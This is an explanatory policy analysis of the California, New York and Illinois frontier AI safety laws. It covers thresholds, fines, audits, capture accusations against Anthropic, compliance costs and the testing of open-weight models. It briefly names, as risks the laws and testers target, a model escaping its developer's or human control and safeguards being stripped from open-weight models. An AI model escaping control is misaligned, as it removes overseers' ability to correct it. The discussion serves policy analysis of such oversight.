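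All three laws are about catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model might cause one, for example, by helping somebody make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for such dangers, decides whether to release a model and protects the model's weights. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report to the state every three months on the risks of models it uses internally.

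The table draws on the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for "large" developers | $500 million | Same | Same |
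| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

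The fines are small by European standards. A company with $50 billion in revenue can be fined up to $1.5 billion for breaching the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but at most $3 million for each violation in New York. The first version of New York's law allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

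The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had also wanted audits in the other two states, but neither law kept them.

### A start-up, a laboratory and a foreign developer

Most AI start-ups never come under these laws, because they train small models or build on other companies' large ones. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, passing the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million.

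A start-up that does train such a model, but earns less than $500 million, must publish a few basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The model card that developers usually publish with a new model is enough. The start-up must also report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish or report does not face them.

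A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is probably exempt, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power the company itself has used. The wording leaves some doubt, since the original training run counts towards the model's total computing power.

Large American laboratories bear nearly all the duties. If the framework, reports and audit cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a firm that has just passed $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The fixed cost favours the biggest laboratories over smaller ones that also count as large, but only slightly. It is also unlikely to stop a firm growing, because a company with $499 million in revenue would probably not turn away customers to save $5 million.

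It is less clear how the law applies to foreign developers of open-weight models. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and deploying a model includes letting others copy it. The law therefore seems to cover a Chinese company that puts a frontier model's weights online for New Yorkers to download. If the company's revenue is less than $500 million, it has the same light duties as an American start-up. Alibaba would have the full set of duties, because the whole group's revenue counts. However, New York would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in America.

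American businesses that host the model might be easier to reach. In New York and Illinois, "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current registration can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Neither law defines that phrase, so a cloud company could reasonably ask whether it is liable for hosting an unregistered model.

Some capable Chinese models may fall outside these laws. The rule of thumb for training computation counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion, so a model of that design would have to train on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The laws also do not explicitly require a developer that distils another company's model to count the computation used to train the original. These laws therefore offer weak protection against Chinese competitors, and they may burden American laboratories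 more than Chinese ones.

### The accusation of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

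Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports Joe Lonsdale's warning that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit if it gained market power, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interested than that of Sacks, who is a venture capitalist as well as a politician's adviser.

Critics on the left, who want more regulation, also distrust the laboratories. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". They have economic grounds for suspicion, because an agreement between competitors to slow down for safety could also let them keep prices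 high, much as the limit on Japanese cars did for American carmakers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

Defenders of the state laws can answer most of these criticisms from the texts. The thresholds spare small firms, and the heavy duties fall on the laboratories accused of wanting them, so SB 53 would have been a poor way for Anthropic to hurt start-ups. California's legislature wrote that it meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

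The accusation is more plausible when the rivals are other large developers. California's legislature also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. A law requiring this costs less for a laboratory that already does it, so SB 53 could give a large laboratory an advantage over its peers. The advantage would be small because the costs are low.

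### How to tell capture from sincere concern

An AI company's support for regulation is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that fears its own technology and one that wants to hamper competitors might back the same bill. Their positions should differ on the details. A company trying to hamper start-ups would oppose exemptions for them. A company sincerely worried about safety should accept rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals, ask for much the same in private as in public, and have held its views before they became profitable.

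The timing favours Anthropic. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company has argued since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. That was well before Kimi K3 threatened anyone's revenue. OpenAI's position on Illinois is also some evidence against the accusation. According to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, OpenAI backed the audit requirement while an industry trade group opposed the bill.

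In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had privately shared with several congressional offices. It would have overridden some state safety rules and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it showed the company's business interests winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government would have to persuade a court before it could stop a model, and would probably depend on an evaluator the laboratory had chosen.

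Cimino replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants and took its risk thresholds from California law. Cimino also said that courts should guard against abuse of a power to halt models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes.

This criticism is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would need demanding rules, but safety advocates accused Anthropic of proposing rules so weak that they would mainly spare the labs from regulation. A self-interested company could want strict or weak rules at different times, but the leaked draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit its own regulation than that it was plotting against start-ups. The draft is also consistent with a company that cares about safety and proposes what it thinks can pass Congress.

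Market data would eventually give better evidence than any of these statements of whether the laws entrench the leading laboratories. If they do, fewer new firms should train models above the threshold than before, after allowing for the rising cost of computing, and developers should cluster just below $500 million in revenue. It is too early to check, since two of the laws have not taken effect.

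### Do differing state laws crush small firms?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar, which makes it hard to sustain another common complaint against them, that fifty different state laws will ruin start-ups. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) does call New York's law "another unique state standard", and cites its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. But a developer that can meet New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day one.

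The complaint is stronger for companies that sell AI for particular uses. According to a commentary in Fortune, states had more than 1,200 AI bills in one year, and at least 145 became law. A company that sells hiring software must test for bias and keep records for four years in California, assess the software's impact in Colorado, and obtain an independent bias audit in New York City.

How much this costs depends on how far the work for one state can serve for another. If complying in the first state costs *F*, and each further state requires a fraction *d* of that work again, the total for *n* states is:

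total = *F* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *d*]

Suppose *F* is $100,000 and the company sells in ten states. If each additional state requires only a fifth of the original work, the total is $280,000. If none of the work carries over, the total is $1 million. For a start-up with $2 million in revenue, those totals are 14% and 50% of revenue. Making the laws more alike could therefore help small firms a great deal, even if no state relaxed its requirements.

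The commentary's own evidence is less convincing. It cites PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, spent more than $344,000 on each deployment and later closed, but does not specify how much of the cost came from differences between states. A self-driving vehicle would need expensive safety approval under a single national law too.

It also cites Harvard researchers who found that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. If revenue and other costs stay the same, that fall of 20 percentage points means the start-up was already spending 10% of its revenue on compliance. For a firm that spent 1%, the same rise would cut the margin by only two points.

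The most quoted figure is that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. The commentary attributes it to "industry estimates", but it almost certainly comes from the consultants' 2021 study of the EU's draft AI Act, which applied it only to high-risk systems and to companies starting from scratch. The figure is not an estimate of the cost of American law, and it cannot measure the cost of a patchwork of laws because the EU draft was a single set of rules.

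The 17% figure is a poor guide to the cost of state laws for firms of any size. At that rate, a laboratory that spent $1 billion on a frontier model would spend $170 million on compliance, far more than a published framework and an annual audit should cost. For a very small company, the figure may be too low, because a fixed cost of $100,000 is 50% of a $200,000 project.

According to the commentary, Chinese companies also benefit from a single national framework. That framework helps them at home, where they can grow before they deal with American law. But a Chinese company that sells hiring software in Colorado must comply with the same law as its American competitors, so the patchwork of state laws gives it no advantage in the American market.

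A federal law could replace the patchwork of state laws, and the White House has pressed for one. In a December 2025 executive order, the president also directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that obstruct national AI policy. Small firms would gain most from national rules for AI used in hiring, lending and similar areas. If Congress replaced only the state laws on frontier AI, the savings would go mainly to large laboratories.

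### Testing every capable model

The state laws mostly require developers to describe what they do about risk. A stricter proposal would ban the sale of any sufficiently capable model until it passes a safety test. Just Security recommends this as an alternative to banning Chinese models. Testers would check whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons and whether it could escape human control, and they would keep testing it after release. The Commerce Department's standards institute has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, so Chinese open-weight models can be tested.

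A ban based on origin would prohibit a harmless Chinese model but not a dangerous American one. Equal testing would judge each model by its own results. A Chinese developer could try to fix a model that failed a test, but it could do nothing about a ban based on its nationality. Equal testing would also be easier to defend under trade law, provided that foreign developers did not have to wait longer or pay more than American ones.

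Proposals differ on who should do the testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license independent organisations for large developers to hire. Just Security would ideally have a neutral international agency do it. An industry body would have the most expertise but also the greatest risk of capture, because established laboratories could write tests that suit their own products.

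Equal treatment also depends on how long each developer waits for testing. An American agency could keep Chinese models out by delaying their tests, much as India kept out Chinese solar panels by not inspecting the factories. A legal deadline for each test would make this harder.

### How an equal test could exclude open-weight models

A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw or update its model would ban open-weight models without mentioning them, because nobody can recall or update published weights.

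A safety test can also put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. Suppose a test allows at most 50 dangerous answers to 1,000 dangerous requests. A closed model whose safeguards let 20 through would pass. An equally capable open-weight model may answer nearly all 1,000 and fail if the testers assume that criminals will remove its safeguards. Such a test would fall mainly on Chinese firms, because they publish the weights of most of their best models, while the leading American laboratories sell access to theirs. It would also hurt American open-weight developers such as Reflection AI.

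Just Security says regulators could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw, but it does not address copies people have already downloaded. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. It adds that anyone can examine an open model for faults, while only the company's staff can see inside a closed one.

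Developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, which adds a real risk, so stricter rules for these models are not always a pretext for protectionism. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a serious flaw after release, and that an update would prevent 95% of the harm. If the harm would be $100 million, the inability to update the model adds an expected cost of $4.75 million, which the benefits of a popular free model could easily exceed. If the harm would be $10 billion, the expected cost is $475 million. Stricter rules for open-weight models are therefore easier to justify when the models could help cause a catastrophe than when they might write a fraudulent email.

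Regulators could keep more open-weight models on the market by measuring how much danger each one adds to what is already available. The three state laws do this only in part. They disregard information that people can find elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. A developer therefore could not defend its new model by showing that an older, freely available one gives the same dangerous answers.

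A law could also require staged release, in which developers at first offer a model only as a service, as Moonshot briefly did with K3. Testers could then find faults while the developer could still correct them.

### Lowering the entry barrier

A legislature can scale duties to the danger of a model as well as to the size of its developer. A revenue threshold protects new firms, but it also gives light duties to a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this gap. A cheap screening test to determine which models need a full evaluation would narrow it. If screening costs $50,000 and one model in 20 needs a full evaluation costing $2 million, the average cost is $150,000 per model. The few small firms whose models needed a full evaluation would still face a large bill and would need help paying it.

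Public funding would provide that help, and it would also stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Illinois forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer or to accept fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want the developer's business the next year. There may also be few auditors at first, which would raise prices. An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 to let the profession grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

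A levy on large developers, rather than general taxes, could pay for the tests. New York and Illinois already charge these developers "pro rata" for the cost of running the laws, but don't specify how to divide it. If ten companies split a $10 million bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest, at $500 million, and 0.001% for one with $100 billion. Dividing the bill by revenue would reduce the burden on newer firms. California has also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could help start-ups and researchers directly if the state finds the money.

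Recognising foreign tests would help developers that sell in several countries. A Canadian start-up that had to pay for a $2 million evaluation in each of America, Europe and South Korea would spend $6 million. If two of them accepted the result from the first and charged $100,000 each to check it, the start-up would spend $2.2 million. So far the state laws provide only for recognising equivalent federal rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, proposed to accept a developer's agreement to follow EU safety requirements, but also proposed to shield developers from liability for some of the worst harms.

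Recognizing a foreign safety test makes sense only if it covers the same danger. China's review concentrates on what a model writes about politics and other sensitive subjects, so an American regulator can learn little from it about biological weapons risk. Governments could instead agree on particular tests, accept results from any competent laboratory, and repeat a few of the tests at random. Open-weight models are easier to check because a regulator that doubts a foreign result can download the model and run the test itself.
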